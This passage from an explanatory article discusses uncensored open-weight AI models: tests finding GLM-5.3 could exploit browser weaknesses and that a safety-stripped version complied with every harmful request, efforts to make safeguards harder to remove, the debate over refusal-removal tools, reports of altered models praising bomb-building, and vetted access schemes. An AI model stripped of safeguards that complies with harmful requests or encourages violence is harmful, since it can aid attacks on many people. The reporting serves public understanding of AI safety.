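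According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit known weaknesses in web browsers in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request. The weights were already public, so the findings could serve only as a warning.

A developer that found such abilities earlier could delay publishing the model or offer it only through a service it controls. Users would lose the benefits of running it privately, and a competitor might publish an equally capable model a few months later. Testing would therefore be much more effective if most leading developers did it.

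Researchers are also trying to make safeguards harder to remove. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an altered model can provide less of it. Michigan Public reports that early research on biological weapons found this could reduce harmful answers. But some of the same knowledge is useful in medicine and research.

This approach suits weapons better than ideologies. A model trained without any text about Holocaust denial can't rebut it, and a community can add its own texts through fine-tuning anyway. Testing and filtering would make a violent person's private model less dangerous, but wouldn't reduce that person's reasons for wanting one.

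### Should anyone be able to have an unrestricted model?

Defenders of unrestricted models say that removing refusals doesn't make a model malicious. The developer of one program that removes them told Stokel-Walker that it turns a model into "an answering machine". Researchers can use such models to study cyberattacks, and the police can use them to simulate terrorist plots. Someone with an embarrassing medical question may not want a company to keep a record of it.

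Defenders also worry about who sets the limits. The same developer told NPR that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structure forever". The Oversight Board doesn't call for unrestricted models, but its results give this worry some support. Many products can use one company's model, so a refusal to criticise the king of Thailand can affect people who have never heard of the company.

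Critics reply that publishing a model without its safeguards helps people who couldn't have removed them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks distributing the altered model to everyone is different. Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries more about encouragement than information. He told NPR that some altered models had responded to the idea of building a bomb with cheerful praise, and imagined the effect on somebody with no other social contact. If such a conversation took place on a private computer, no company would see it, and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

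Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it easier to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

The critics' case is strongest for models that could give substantial help with a biological or cyber attack, because one user could harm many people. It is much weaker for models that write offensive jokes or one-sided essays, which people can already write themselves. A single rule for all uncensored models would treat both kinds alike.

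Vetted access is a partial compromise. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.1 to the public, and lets approved people and organisations use the same model with looser safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1. This helps a biologist at a recognised laboratory but not a hobbyist who wants privacy. People who fear that only the powerful will get unrestricted models see it as a sign that this is starting to happen.
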